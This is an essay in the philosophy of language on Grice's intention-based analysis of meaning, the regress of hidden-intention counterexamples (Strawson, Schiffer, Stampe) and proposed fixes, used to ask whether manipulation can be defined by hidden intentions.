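# Defining manipulation by nested intentions, and the regress problem in Grice's analysis of meaning

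## Grice's analysis of meaning and the question about manipulation

In the philosophy of language, speaker meaning is what a person means by an utterance or gesture on a particular occasion, as opposed to what the words mean in the language. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) argued that to mean something in this sense is to have certain intentions about an audience, including the intention that the audience recognise what one intends. Later philosophers found cases that fit his analysis even though the speaker keeps a further intention secret. Secret intentions also seem to be what distinguishes manipulation, so the dispute about meaning bears on whether manipulation can be defined by what the manipulator intends.

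Suppose that Tom is about to accept a job at a firm that his friend Nadia knows is close to bankruptcy. She could tell him, "Don't take it, they're running out of money." Or she could print a newspaper report on the firm's debts and leave it in the office printer just before Tom collects his own pages, so that he thinks he found it by luck. Either way, Tom ends up with the same true belief, and Nadia wishes him well. The difference is that when she speaks, she wants Tom to see that she is trying to warn him, but when she plants the page, she wants him to miss this, perhaps because he has grown tired of her advice and would discount anything from her.

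### The 1957 analysis

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) began by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient has measles. By contrast, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left, and somebody meant something by the rings. Grice called this second kind of meaning "nonnatural". He took what a particular person means on a particular occasion as basic, and hoped to use it to explain the standing meaning of words.

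Grice wanted to replace C. L. Stevenson's theory, on which a sign has meaning, roughly, because it tends to produce an attitude in hearers and to result from that attitude in speakers. Grice replied that people who see a man put on a tail coat tend to conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat does not mean that he is. A theory of general tendencies also did not account for what a speaker means on a particular occasion, which may differ from what the sign usually means.

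Grice first proposed that a person means something by an act if he intends it to produce a belief in an audience. He rejected this at once, because a man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will think B did it, intends to produce a belief, but we would not say that he meant, by leaving the handkerchief, that B was the murderer. Vocal acts raise the same problem. In an example from the Open University's free course *Language and thought*, someone hides in a bedroom cupboard at night and utters Russian-sounding nonsense so that the owner will believe the ghost of a Russian émigré haunts the house. Both schemes depend on hiding the intention. A detective who knew who had left the handkerchief would not suspect B. Grice therefore added that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise his intention to produce the belief.

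This still counts too many cases as meaning. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognise that intention, but he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her. To explain the difference, Grice compared two ways of informing a Mr X about his wife. In one, Grice shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X. In the other, he draws the same scene and shows Mr X the drawing. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had found it in his room by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises anyone's intention. The drawing would lead him to a belief about his wife only if he thought Grice was trying to inform him, rather than doodling or attempting a work of art. Grice judged that he would mean something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

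Grice concluded that the speaker must also intend the audience to respond partly because they recognize the speaker's intention. The same condition distinguishes requests from other ways of getting someone to do something. If I throw a pound note out of the window to get a greedy man to leave my room, I mean nothing by it, since he will go after the money whatever he thinks I intend. But if I point to the door, I rely on him to recognize that I want him to leave.

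A deliberate frown seems to pose a problem for this condition, because an onlooker will probably conclude that the frowner is displeased whether the frown is spontaneous or deliberate. Grice answered that an onlooker who knows the frown is deliberate has grounds for that conclusion only if he takes the frown as an attempt to convey displeasure.

Grice also required that the response be one the audience can control, such as a belief they could refuse to form, and that recognising the intention be for them "a reason and not merely a cause". He imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognises a certain grunt as an attempt to make him blush. The recognition produces the blush, but the man can't control it, and Grice denied that the grunt means anything.

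Why should another person's intention be any reason to believe something? Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, answers that someone who tells you a thing openly takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Tom has evidence about the firm from the page he found in the printer, and it may be good evidence, but he lacks this other kind of reason because nobody has openly told him what he read there.

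### Writing the intentions down

Let I1 be the speaker's intention to produce a response in the audience, I2 the intention that the audience recognise I1, I3 the intention that the audience recognise I2, and so on. Every intention above I1 is an embedded intention, meaning an intention about another intention. The requirement that recognition serve as a reason doesn't fit naturally into this series, because it concerns what the recognition is for, so it is simplest to leave it unnumbered and call it the reason condition. Some expositions do number it. The University of Washington handout *Grice on Meaning*, for example, puts it third and I3 fourth.

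An everyday example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005). You have stopped at a junction at night, and the driver of an oncoming car flashes her headlights at you. Her intentions are these:

- I1: she intends you to believe that your lights are off.
- I2: she intends you to recognise I1.
- Reason condition: she intends your recognition of I1 to be part of your reason for believing that your lights are off.
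- I3: she intends you to recognise I2.

Grice's 1957 analysis requires I1, I2 and the reason condition. It does not require I3, although an ordinary driver presumably also has that intention, or would say she did if asked.

Nobody supposes she runs through the list before reaching for the switch. Grice said he did not want to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought we attribute intentions to speakers much as we do to anyone else, from the normal consequences of their actions, the context, and their obvious purposes. For example, when a man calls for a pump at a fire, we infer from the context that he does not want a bicycle pump.

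Grice also restricted which intentions count towards meaning. If I give a man information to get him to do something, I mean the information, but my further purpose is not part of what I mean. A speaker can therefore mean something sincerely and openly, and manipulate the listener with the same remark. For example, Nadia might openly tell Tom that the firm is short of money, and she might do this because she wants the job herself. Her warning then meets every condition of the 1957 analysis, even though her motive is hidden.

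Critics have also found the analysis too strict. Someone who supplies the name "Rose" to a friend who has forgotten it expects the word to jog her memory, whatever she makes of his intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* points out that a student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 does not intend to give the examiner a belief he already has. A diarist may have no audience. Among other repairs, Grice changed the response that a statement aims at in 1968, so that the hearer need only come to think that the speaker believes what he says. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer went further and dropped the reason condition. These objections are serious for a theory of meaning, but none of them depends on a speaker concealing anything, and concealment is what connects the analysis to manipulation.

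### Absent and hidden intentions

A person without I2 may have no intention about whether the audience recognises I1, or she may intend that the audience not recognise it. The second is a much stronger condition than merely lacking I2. A hidden intention, in the sense that matters for manipulation, is one that its holder intends the other person not to recognise.

A host who switches on the porch light to show his guests which house is his may not care whether they realise why it is on. The man with the handkerchief does care, because his plan fails if the detective realises what he is doing. Nadia could be in either position. If she had left the page in the printer without caring whether Tom would guess who put it there, her intention would have been unannounced but not concealed.

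Neither such a host nor the man with the handkerchief has I2, so requiring it excludes both. Grice did not need to distinguish the two kinds of case in 1957, but a definition of manipulation has to, because people influence one another all the time without drawing attention to it. For example, they dress up for interviews to make a good impression, and few would call that manipulative.

Insinuation falls somewhere in between. Elizabeth Camp, whose definition Maciej Witek quotes, describes it as "off-record" communication in which the speaker's main point remains unstated. Someone who insinuates that a colleague drinks wants the listener to get the idea but also wants to be able to deny suggesting it. She does not hide her intention to plant the suspicion as the handkerchief man hides his, because she would be disappointed if it went entirely unnoticed. Witek finds a tension between the communicative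 and off-record sides of insinuation, which is easy to understand on Grice's picture of communication.

This distinction allows openness to be defined fairly exactly. A speaker is open when none of their relevant intentions is hidden from the audience, even if some are left unmentioned. Whether a speaker counts as open therefore depends heavily on which intentions are relevant, as Nadia's intention to get Tom's job shows.

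### Where manipulation comes in

Writers on the subject usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe persuasion as offering someone reasons they can evaluate, and coercion as narrowing someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. They call both "forthright" because the person someone is trying to influence usually knows what is going on. On their account, manipulation is hidden, and people who find out about it afterwards feel played.

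An honest persuader would lose nothing if the target saw his intention. A robber who says "your money or your life" needs his victim to see what he intends, and he arguably satisfies every condition that Grice laid down for meaning something. The man with the handkerchief would fail if the target saw his intention, because his influence works only as long as the target does not know what he is trying to do. That is the main reason for thinking that a hidden intention marks manipulation. It also explains why failing to mean something is no sign of manipulation. Grice means nothing by handing Mr X the photograph, but if he does so openly, he has hidden nothing from him.

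Current research on AI systems distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation in similar terms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as relying on "transparent goals", and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often "obscuring the influencer's intentions". D'Ambrosio (2025), in *A Theory of Manipulative Speech*, connects the idea directly with Grice's work on conversation. On his account, a manipulative speaker pursues her own goals at the audience's expense while taking steps to appear cooperative.

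Not everyone agrees that hiddenness defines manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly count nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulation, yet a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that many hidden influences are not manipulative, so hiddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient. The nagging teenager is evidence against the claim that all manipulation involves a hidden intention, but not against the weaker claim that one large class of manipulation does. That class includes the manipulation by Shakespeare's Iago, who wants Othello to think he is a friend while he works to destroy him.

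For that class, it matters what it takes for an intention to be in the open, and Grice's analysis does not fully settle this. I2 brings I1 into the open, but nothing in the 1957 conditions does the same for I2, so a speaker could have I2 and still hide it. The obvious remedy is to require I3 as well, but a speaker could then hide I3, which would call for I4, and so on. The first question is whether anyone can fix the number of intentions that speaker meaning requires, or at least state the requirement without an endless list. The second is whether a definition of manipulation has the same problem. If manipulating someone means influencing them through a hidden intention, and philosophers cannot say how many intentions must be in the open before nothing is hidden, the definition might be as hard to complete as Grice's. But it might avoid the problem, because a single hidden intention could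 be enough to make someone a manipulator, whereas openness requires that no intention be hidden.

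## How counterexamples add further intentions, and whether the number can be fixed

Having I2 while keeping it secret takes a contrived situation. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, imagined a man who arranges fake evidence for some claim where another person is bound to see it. The man knows that the other person is watching him do this, but the watcher does not know that he knows.

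Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, gives a concrete version of the case. Your friend is about to buy a house that you think has rats. You don't want to tell him directly, so you let some rats loose in the house, knowing that he is watching and that he thinks you haven't noticed him. He has seen where these rats came from, so he won't treat them as evidence of an infestation. But he will conclude that you want him to think the house has rats, and he will assume that you wouldn't want him to think so unless it were true.

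You have I1, because you intend him to believe that the house has rats, and I2, because you intend him to recognise that intention. You also satisfy the reason condition, since you expect that recognition to convince him. Yet Neale thinks it would be wrong to say that you meant, by letting the rats loose, that the house is infested. Strawson's explanation is that the watcher thinks you are trying to make him aware of a fact, but does not think you are trying to "let him know" it, as you would be if you told him. Someone who doesn't try to have his action taken in that way is not trying to communicate, so Strawson added I3, the intention that the audience recognise I2.

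Strawson's description doesn't settle whether the man hides I2 or merely lacks I3. The man knows that the watcher has misread the situation, but Strawson does not say that he wants to keep it that way. An example by Dennis Stampe, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids this ambiguity. An employee is playing bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. He also wants the boss to know this, but the boss would dislike anything as crude as a signal. So when the employee picks up a good hand, he gives a smile that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous smile of pleasure. He wants the boss to spot the difference, reason that nobody would bluff his own boss at bridge, and conclude that the employee has a good hand and was hoping to pass the smile off as an involuntary giveaway.

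The employee hides I2 in the full sense, because his plan depends on the boss believing that he has caught the employee out. If the boss realised that he was supposed to see through the smile, the smile would become the kind of signal he dislikes. I3 excludes this case as well, so the case adds no further intention to the list. But it shows that this kind of deception need not involve any falsehood about the world. The hand is good, the employee wants his boss to win, and the boss is wrong only about how he found out.

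### Hiding the reason

Adding I3 leaves another gap, because the reason condition also describes an intention, and a speaker can hide that one instead. Let R1 be the intention that the audience respond partly because they recognise I1. R2 is the intention that they recognise R1, and R3 is the intention that they recognise R2.

Stephen Schiffer found a case that exploits the gap by changing Grice's 1957 banknote example, and Grice discussed the new version in *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969). The unwanted visitor is greedy but also proud. His host throws a five-pound note out of the window so contemptuously that the visitor can see that the host wants him gone and that he is supposed to notice this. The host wants him to think: "He expects me to run after the money. I won't stoop to that, but I won't stay where I'm not wanted either." The visitor then leaves because the host wants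 him to, as the host intended.

The host has I1, I2, I3 and R1, but he hides R1, since the visitor must believe that the host was counting on his greed. Grice did not think the host meant anything by throwing the note. The analysis has to require R2 to exclude the case.

In Schiffer's next example, a man hides R2. He sings "Tipperary" in a raucous voice to get a listener to leave the room. He wants the listener to think: "He wants me to believe that he's trying to drive me out with the noise, but he really wants me to leave because I can see that he wants me to." The listener is right about what the singer really wants but wrong to think that the singer was trying to keep it from him, since the singer had planned for him to work it out. Excluding this case requires R3.

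| Case | Intentions present | Intention hidden | What the target wrongly believes | Clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranged evidence (Strawson) | I1, I2, R1 | I2 and R1, if the arranger wants the watcher to stay mistaken | The arranger thinks nobody is watching | I3 |
| Smile at bridge (Stampe) | I1, I2, R1 | I2 and R1 | The employee wanted the smile to pass as genuine | I3 |
| Five-pound note (Schiffer) | I1, I2, I3, R1 | R1 | The host was relying on greed | R2 |
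| "Tipperary" (Schiffer) | I1, I2, I3, R1, R2 | R2 | The singer wanted to conceal R1 | R3 |

Even the number of intentions depends on how one sets out the clauses. If you recognise that someone is relying on your recognising I1, you have more or less recognised I2. R2 would therefore have excluded the rats and the smile without I3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes straight from the 1957 conditions to R2. In its version of Schiffer's series, Alice sings "Moon Over Miami" badly so that Bob will leave. Bob thinks she is relying on the noise, but she is actually relying on his seeing that she wants him gone.

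### The regress argument

After adding I3, Strawson remarked that he had no proof that his list was complete. He thought the way was open to "a regressive series of intentions that intentions should be recognized". Schiffer argued that one could in principle keep building such examples without end. The argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who means something hides none of the intentions that make up her meaning it.
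2. Any finite list of such intentions leaves at least one that the list does not require her to bring into the open.
3. For any such list, there could be a speaker who has every intention on it and hides one of those.
4. By premise 1, that speaker does not mean anything, although she satisfies the whole list.
5. So no finite list of this kind is sufficient for speaker meaning.
6. Adding an intention that the hidden one be recognised only produces a longer finite list, and premises 2 to 4 apply to that list too.

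An analysis of this form must therefore either go on for ever or let in cases that it should exclude.

According to Premise 3, a new counterexample is always available, and there is a recipe for producing one. In each case above, the target thinks he has seen further into the plan than the other person wanted. In the next case, the other person intends the target to uncover what the previous target thought he had uncovered. For example, the proud visitor thinks the host was hoping he would chase the money. The listener in the "Tipperary" case sees through a pretence of that sort, as the singer planned.

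The regress affects listeners as well as speakers. Strawson suggested that to understand an utterance, a listener must take the speaker to have the whole set of intentions, including I3. If the set grows, the listener has more intentions to recognize, and understanding the driver who flashes her headlights would take far more thought than anyone gives to it.

In 1969, Grice considered whether an endless series of intentions would matter, and then whether premise 3 was true. Philosophers have since tried to avoid premise 2 by using a self-referring intention, which the speaker intends the audience to recognize, or to replace the list of intentions with mutual knowledge.

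### When a regress is harmless

Some endless series are harmless. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on without end. The fact that snow is white guarantees every later step. A regress is vicious when each step requires the next one to be completed first. For example, if everyone had to borrow a pound before lending one, nobody could ever lend one.

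Grice considered comparing the series of intentions with the series that runs from knowing something to knowing that one knows it, and so on. If anyone who meets the conditions for knowing something also meets the conditions for knowing that he knows it, the knowledge series would be as harmless as the one about truth. Grice doubted that the intentions work like this, because philosophers had added each new clause to exclude somebody who satisfied all the earlier ones. For example, the host who throws the five-pound note has I1, I2, I3 and R1 but lacks R2. Having the earlier intentions does not guarantee having the next, so each clause imposes a further condition.

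The supposition about knowledge is questionable. An anxious student may know that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 but believe that he is only guessing. If people can know things without knowing that they know them, the two series look more alike, but neither looks harmless. Grice imagined defining "superknowing" as knowing something, knowing that one knows it, and so on without end, and asked whether this definition would be legitimate. The definition would not be circular, and he granted that the endless analysis of meaning would not be either, but a definition that isn't circular can still have conditions that no one could meet.

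An infinite list of conditions is not always too demanding, because a single fact can satisfy all of them. A woman who is two metres tall is taller than one metre, one and a half metres, one and three quarters, and so on. The regress of intentions would be harmless in the same way if a single fact about speakers who are open about their intentions guaranteed every clause. But if anyone could identify that fact, it would make a better definition than the list.

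### Grice's argument from practical limits

Grice's second response was that the regress might never start. People cannot intend to achieve what they see no chance of achieving. A poor swimmer may wish to swim the Atlantic, but he can't intend to if he is sure he will fail. In these examples, the schemer intends to get an audience to reason in a certain way, so the schemer must think the audience might manage it. Each new counterexample requires more complicated reasoning, and the schemer must also provide a clue that will start the audience on it. Grice thought the reasoning would become impossibly difficult at an early stage. Nobody could then have the intentions that the next counterexample requires, and premise 3 would be false. He suspected that the existing examples had already reached or even passed this limit.

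He tested this on the "Tipperary" case and was baffled about what would lead the listener to believe that the singer wants to seem to be driving him out with the noise. Grice tried giving the singer a nasal tone that most people dislike but this listener doesn't mind. The singer knows that the listener doesn't mind it, and the listener knows that the singer knows, but thinks the singer is unaware that he knows. The listener can then work out that the singer can't expect the noise to drive him away, though the singer may want him to think that he does. Grice thought the listener would be at a loss here, since he could not tell from the singing that the singer wants him to leave because he has seen that he is unwanted.

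The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repairs the example by having Alice arrange for a friend to text Bob a warning. The text says that the next time he intrudes on her singing, she will pretend to be relying on the noise, but will really want him to leave because he sees that she wants him to. Bob thinks the friend has revealed Alice's secret plan. A few days after the first incident, he walks in on Alice again, and she sings "Tipperary". He leaves for the reason she intended, but believes she was trying to hide that intention from him.

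I think this works. The message provides the clue that Grice could not find, and it saves Bob the reasoning that Grice thought too difficult. Grice had assumed that the audience must work out the scheme from the performance itself, but a schemer can also arrange for the audience to be told about it.

Suppose Alice repeats the trick by having a second friend tell Bob that she was behind the first message. Bob now recognises R2, as she intends, so she has R3. But he thinks the second friend has betrayed her, so he does not realise that she has R3. This is a counterexample to the list that ends with R3. After a few more messages Bob would lose track or stop reading them, so there is probably a practical limit. But it lies further along than Grice suspected, and it depends on Bob's patience and on how many friends Alice can recruit.

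Bennett (1973), in *The Meaning-Nominalist Strategy*, took a similar view. He asked what would justify an observer in attributing beliefs about this sort of scheming to members of an imaginary tribe. The observer would need "a good head for heights", he wrote, but it could no doubt be done. He also thought that observers should attribute the simplest beliefs and intentions that explain what people do, so they would seldom have grounds for attributing anything so elaborate. That is a good reason to expect such schemes to be rare, but the regress argument requires only that they be possible.

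Grice's principle also limits what honest speakers can intend. To have R3, the driver who flashes her headlights must think that you might recognise R2, but she has surely never considered whether you might. An analysis therefore can't guard against counterexamples by requiring every intention a schemer might hide. If it did, it would imply that most people mean nothing by most of what they say.

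### The problem of the unstated number

Grice admitted that even if his argument succeeded, it would leave an uncomfortable situation in which we might know that speaker meaning doesn't require infinitely many intentions but couldn't say how many it does require. He added that the number might vary with the circumstances, including the intelligence of the speaker and the audience.

To see why that is troubling, suppose that Nadia warns Tom about the firm and then gives his ten-year-old son the same warning. Both times she has I1, I2, I3 and R1, hides nothing, and has never thought about R2. Tom could follow a scheme like the one with the five-pound note, but the boy could not. If the analysis requires only enough clauses to exclude the schemes that a particular audience could follow, it requires R2 for Tom but not for his son. It then implies that Nadia meant something when she warned the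 boy but nothing when she warned Tom. It can't be right that her warning to Tom means nothing just because somebody else could have played a cleverer trick on him.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that Schiffer and others made to the practical limit. The limit gives no exact stopping point, and it relies on contingent facts about people's mental abilities when the definition should rest on the nature of communication. If people became better at following complicated schemes, the definition of meaning would grow longer even if their ordinary conversations did not change. The definition also would not help with disputed cases, because someone who thinks that the "Tipperary" singer means something could stop at R2, and someone who disagrees could insist on R3.

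Strawson called the openness of a speaker's intentions "logically embarrassing" because he saw no easy way to complete the list, but he did not think a regress was necessarily objectionable. He also made good use of the idea without completing the list. He held that the intentions involved in acts like warning have "essential avowability", meaning that the speaker could declare them without defeating her purpose. Someone who shows off wants to be admired but would rather the audience didn't notice this, because noticing might disgust them. Someone who insinuates something couldn't declare his intention either. We can tell both apart from warning without settling whether the list stops at R2 or R3, and the same is true of nearly everything people say to one another.

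Bennett was willing to do without a complete definition. He thought that requiring both necessary and sufficient conditions was "heroic" and did not seem humanly manageable on the evidence so far. He looked only for sufficient conditions for a basic kind of meaning, and planned to deal with other kinds later. In his central example, one member of a tribe without language acts out a man being hit on the head, and another steps out from under a palm tree just before a coconut falls.

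This approach means Bennett doesn't have to say which intentions every speaker must have. But it doesn't remove the regress, because he still claims that the conditions are sufficient, and the counterexamples show that they are not. He dealt with the counterexamples by borrowing an idea from Grice and ruling out all such cross-purposes at once. His condition is that the audience must not believe that the speaker is relying on one thing while expecting them to think he is relying on another.

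A requirement can reasonably vary from case to case if one rule explains the variation. The safe distance between two cars, for example, depends on their speed and the state of the road. A defender of the variable list could offer the rule that a speaker needs however many intentions it takes for none of them to be hidden. That rule gives the right answer about Nadia, who hides nothing from Tom or his son. But anyone who uses it must already understand what it is for an intention to be hidden, and can therefore leave out the number.

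### Kauffeld's defence of the complexity

Many philosophers thought the analysis was too complicated long before it reached R3. Kauffeld (2006), in *Grice's Analysis Of Utterance-Meaning And Cicero's Catilinarian Apostrophe*, cites critics who object that even I3 attributes far more to speakers than simply saying something usually involves. Many prefer a version in which the speaker only has to make I1 apparent, but Kauffeld argues that this would leave out something important.

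He relies on an account by Stampe, who also devised the bridge example. Like Moran, Stampe holds that a speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she tells you. He adds that you could blame her if it turned out to be false, so you can reason that she would not take that risk unless she were telling the truth. I3 matters because, without it, Mary could want you to believe that Uncle Bill has died and merely let you notice that she wants this. You may then think you discovered what she wants by yourself, and she has not openly taken responsibility for anything.

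Kauffeld finds a real example in a speech of 63 BC. Cicero, then consul of Rome, had learned from an informer that the senator Catiline was planning an uprising and intended to have Cicero killed. He called a meeting of the Senate, which Catiline attended. Cicero wanted the senators to regard Catiline as a *hostis*, an enemy of the state who had lost the protection of the law. But he had no firm evidence, and if he had accused Catiline to the Senate, he would have had to prove it.

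So Cicero addressed most of the speech to Catiline and let the senators listen. He described, in far more detail than Catiline needed, the conspirators' meeting place, their division of Italy among themselves and their plan to assassinate him. He challenged Catiline to deny the charges and treated his silence as confirmation. Kauffeld argues that the senators could hardly miss what Cicero wanted them to conclude, yet Cicero refused to say it to them. When Catiline tried to reply, the senators shouted him down and he stormed out.

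This is good evidence that making an intention apparent differs from openly declaring it, and that the difference can matter a great deal to a speaker. It is weaker evidence that I3 accounts for the difference. Roman senators were experienced listeners, so many of them must have realised that Cicero wanted them to see what he was doing, and he may well have expected them to. If so, he had I3 towards the Senate and still had not told the senators that Catiline was an enemy of the state. He avoided the responsibility that comes with making an accusation, and it isn't obvious that any number of intentions about recognition would give a speaker that responsibility.

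Kauffeld also believes that Stampe's account stops the regress. On that account, the audience's reason for responding must be that the speaker would not openly risk blame for speaking falsely, and recognising what she wants is not enough. The proud visitor and the man who hears "Tipperary" leave because they know they are unwelcome, and nobody has vouched for the truth of anything, so neither case meets this condition, however many intentions it involves.

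It is hard to say what makes the risk open. Suppose a politician pretends not to know that her microphone is on and "confides" to an aide that taxes will have to rise. She wants the public to believe it because they think she would never have chosen to tell them. Stampe's condition excludes her because she has not openly taken responsibility to the public for what she said. But explaining why she has not requires saying that she is hiding her intention that the public hear her. Stampe's account therefore relies on a distinction between open and hidden intentions, which the numbered clauses were supposed to explain.

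## Forbidding hidden reliance instead of adding intentions

A definition can forbid a speaker to hide intentions instead of listing the ones the speaker must bring into the open. Grice tried this in his 1969 paper, in Redefinition II, Version B. It keeps the three intentions of the 1957 analysis (I1, I2 and R1) and adds a single prohibitive clause.

The clause concerns what Grice called an inference-element, which is any premise or step of reasoning that the audience uses to reach their response. When the oncoming driver flashes her headlights, for example, you use the premise that she wants you to believe your lights are off. Grice's clause requires that there be no inference-element E for which both of these conditions hold:

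- The speaker intends the audience to rely on E in reaching their response.
- The speaker intends the audience to think that she intends them not to rely on E.

In symbols, let Int[p] mean that the speaker intends that p, Bel[p] that the audience believes that p, and Rely(E) that the audience relies on E. The clause is then:

¬∃E ( Int[Rely(E)] ∧ Int[Bel[Int[¬Rely(E)]]] )

Neither condition is suspicious by itself. Every speaker who wants a reasoned response satisfies the first. A job applicant satisfies the second if she tells her cousin, who is hiring, to ignore that they are related. If she means it, she satisfies only that condition and has done nothing underhand. She satisfies both if she is secretly counting on family feeling.

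### One prohibition for several cases

In the bridge case, the boss's reasoning starts from the premise that the smile is deliberate. The employee wants the boss to use that premise, but also to think that he was meant to miss it and take the smile as spontaneous. If E is that premise, both conditions hold and the clause excludes the case.

In the five-pound note case, E is the premise that the host wants the visitor gone. The host wants the visitor to leave because of E, and wants him to think the host meant him to leave for the money. The longer list of intentions needed I3 to exclude the smile and R2 to exclude the note, but the prohibition excludes both.

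Forbidding hidden reliance also solves the problem about the number of intentions. The clause is the same for every audience, and Nadia meets it both when she warns Tom and when she warns his son, so she means something by both warnings. Speakers only need to have no devious plan to meet the clause, which is true of most people most of the time.

### What the clause lets through

The "Tipperary" case is harder to exclude. The obvious choice for E is again the premise that the singer wants the listener gone. The singer wants the listener to leave because of that premise, but also wants him to work out that this was the real plan. The listener therefore doesn't think the singer intended him to ignore the premise, so the second condition fails.

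A defender of the clause could instead take E to be the listener's conclusion about the singer's real plan. The singer wants the listener to reach that conclusion and to think that the singer hoped he wouldn't. If the conclusion counts as an inference-element, the clause excludes the case after all. But suppose the listener is so touchy that he leaves any room as soon as he feels unwanted. He would still draw the conclusion about the plan, but his decision to leave would not depend on it. The singer would then satisfy Grice's definition while still hiding what he hid before.

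So the clause forbids speakers to hide what the audience's reasoning depends on, but allows them to hide intentions that make no difference to it. Someone could reply that such a hidden intention does no harm, and that the singer really has told the touchy listener to go. Schiffer would disagree, because he thought every intention needed for meaning something must be in the open.

Bennett took his ban on cross-purposes from Grice, but Bennett's is about what the audience believes, while Grice's is about what the speaker intends. This small change reverses the results. The "Tipperary" listener believes that the singer is playing a double game, so Bennett's condition excludes the case. The proud visitor doesn't believe this of the host, who seems to him to be openly counting on his greed, so Bennett's condition, if extended from statements to requests, doesn't exclude the five-pound note case.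 In general, the condition excludes cases in which the target suspects a double game, but not those in which the target is completely deceived.

### Meaning as an ideal

Thirteen years later, Grice (1982), in *Meaning revisited*, returned to the endless series of intentions and treated it as an ideal. Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, quotes him as holding that nobody could actually have an infinitely expanded intention, but that this state can still serve as a limit. An actual case of meaning something only has to approximate it. Similarly, people call a table flat if it has no bumps that matter, even though no table is perfectly flat.

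Grice used this pattern elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that one must first say what good reasoning is, and can then apply the word "reasoning" to whatever comes close enough to it. In a passage that Neale quotes from the 1982 paper, Grice also says that a word's meaning depends on what it is "in general optimal" for speakers to do with it, and adds that speakers need not always have the optimal intentions.

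It is less clear what counts as coming close to the ideal. The number of intentions can't be the measure because, as Recanati points out, a speaker might have any number of intentions in the series and still not be communicating openly, if she intends the audience not to recognise the last of them. A driver who has only the first few and conceals nothing comes closer. On Recanati's reading of Grice, what matters is that the speaker has no "sneaky" intention. The ban on sneaky intentions therefore decides cases without help from the ideal. The ideal may still help to explain why the ban belongs in a definition of meaning, since hiding an intention would be a failure to do what communicators ideally do. Neale finds only tentative remarks to this effect at the end of the 1982 paper, where Grice seems to connect the ban with the relation between value and rationality.

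Recanati turned the idea into an exact condition. He defined a set that contains the speaker's basic intention towards the audience and, for every intention in the set, the intention that the audience recognise it. The set therefore contains I1, I2, I3 and so on without end. The speaker's intention is "default reflexive" if she has no intention inconsistent with any member of the set. She doesn't need to have all the intentions in the set, so a human mind can meet the condition.

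This ban reaches further than the one that Neale proposes. Neale's definition has three parts:

1. The speaker intends the audience actively to entertain a thought.
2. The speaker intends the audience to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker does not intend to deceive the audience about either of these intentions.

Suppose you let the rats loose while your friend watches, as before, but you also arrange for a neighbour to tell him that you know he is there. He realises that you want him to see what you are trying to make him believe. He is right about both intentions Neale lists, and his only mistake is thinking that the neighbour told him against your wishes. Neale's third part doesn't exclude this case, but Recanati's condition does, because the set includes the intention that your friend recognise I3, and you are hiding I3.

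Neale and Recanati both drop R1, the intention that the audience respond partly because they recognise I1. One of Neale's reasons is that a person who says "I can speak in a squeaky voice" in a squeaky voice surely means it, although the voice proves the point whatever anyone thinks of her intentions. Without R1, both definitions allow that Schiffer's host can mean, by throwing the five-pound note, that he wants the visitor to leave. He hides only his reliance on the visitor's pride. He doesn't hide that he wants the visitor to leave, or that he wants the visitor to notice this. This result isn't absurd, given how contemptuously he throws the note. If it is right, someone can openly mean one thing and still deceive the audience about how he expects to influence them.

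### Pretending to hide something

Schiffer raised a new difficulty when Recanati read his paper at a conference in Cargèse. A speaker who hides nothing might still want her audience to believe that she is hiding something. For example, Nadia might warn Tom straightforwardly but act shifty so that he will suspect her of concealing part of what she intends. Schiffer thought that such a speaker was not wholly open, even though none of her intentions conflicts with the series.

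Recanati replied by strengthening I2. The speaker must intend the audience to recognise her basic intention and to recognise it as open. Nadia doesn't, since she wants Tom to think it isn't open. A more devious speaker could want the audience to think that she wants them to think she is hiding something. To exclude her, Recanati applied the ban to the strengthened intention as well. He doesn't need a new clause for each further trick, because the ban covers an endless set all at once.

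This keeps the definition finite but makes it less simple. A ban was attractive because ordinary speakers satisfy it without thinking about it, but the strengthened I2 requires them to intend that the audience see them as open. The driver who flashes her headlights has probably never considered whether she looks as if she is hiding something. Recanati might say that she would have the intention if anyone asked, much as Grice said of intentions in general. It would be simpler to accept that Nadia means what she says and is also play-acting.

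### Speakers who don't care

A ban on hiding doesn't by itself ensure that a speaker is trying to communicate. Recanati considers a speaker who wants to give a listener a reason to believe something but doesn't mind whether he recognises this intention. The listener recognises it and sees that she doesn't mind. Nothing is hidden, but Recanati denies that this is communication because she didn't specifically intend him to recognise her intention. The same is true of the indifferent host with the porch light. The definition therefore still needs I2, and the ban replaces only the intentions above I2.

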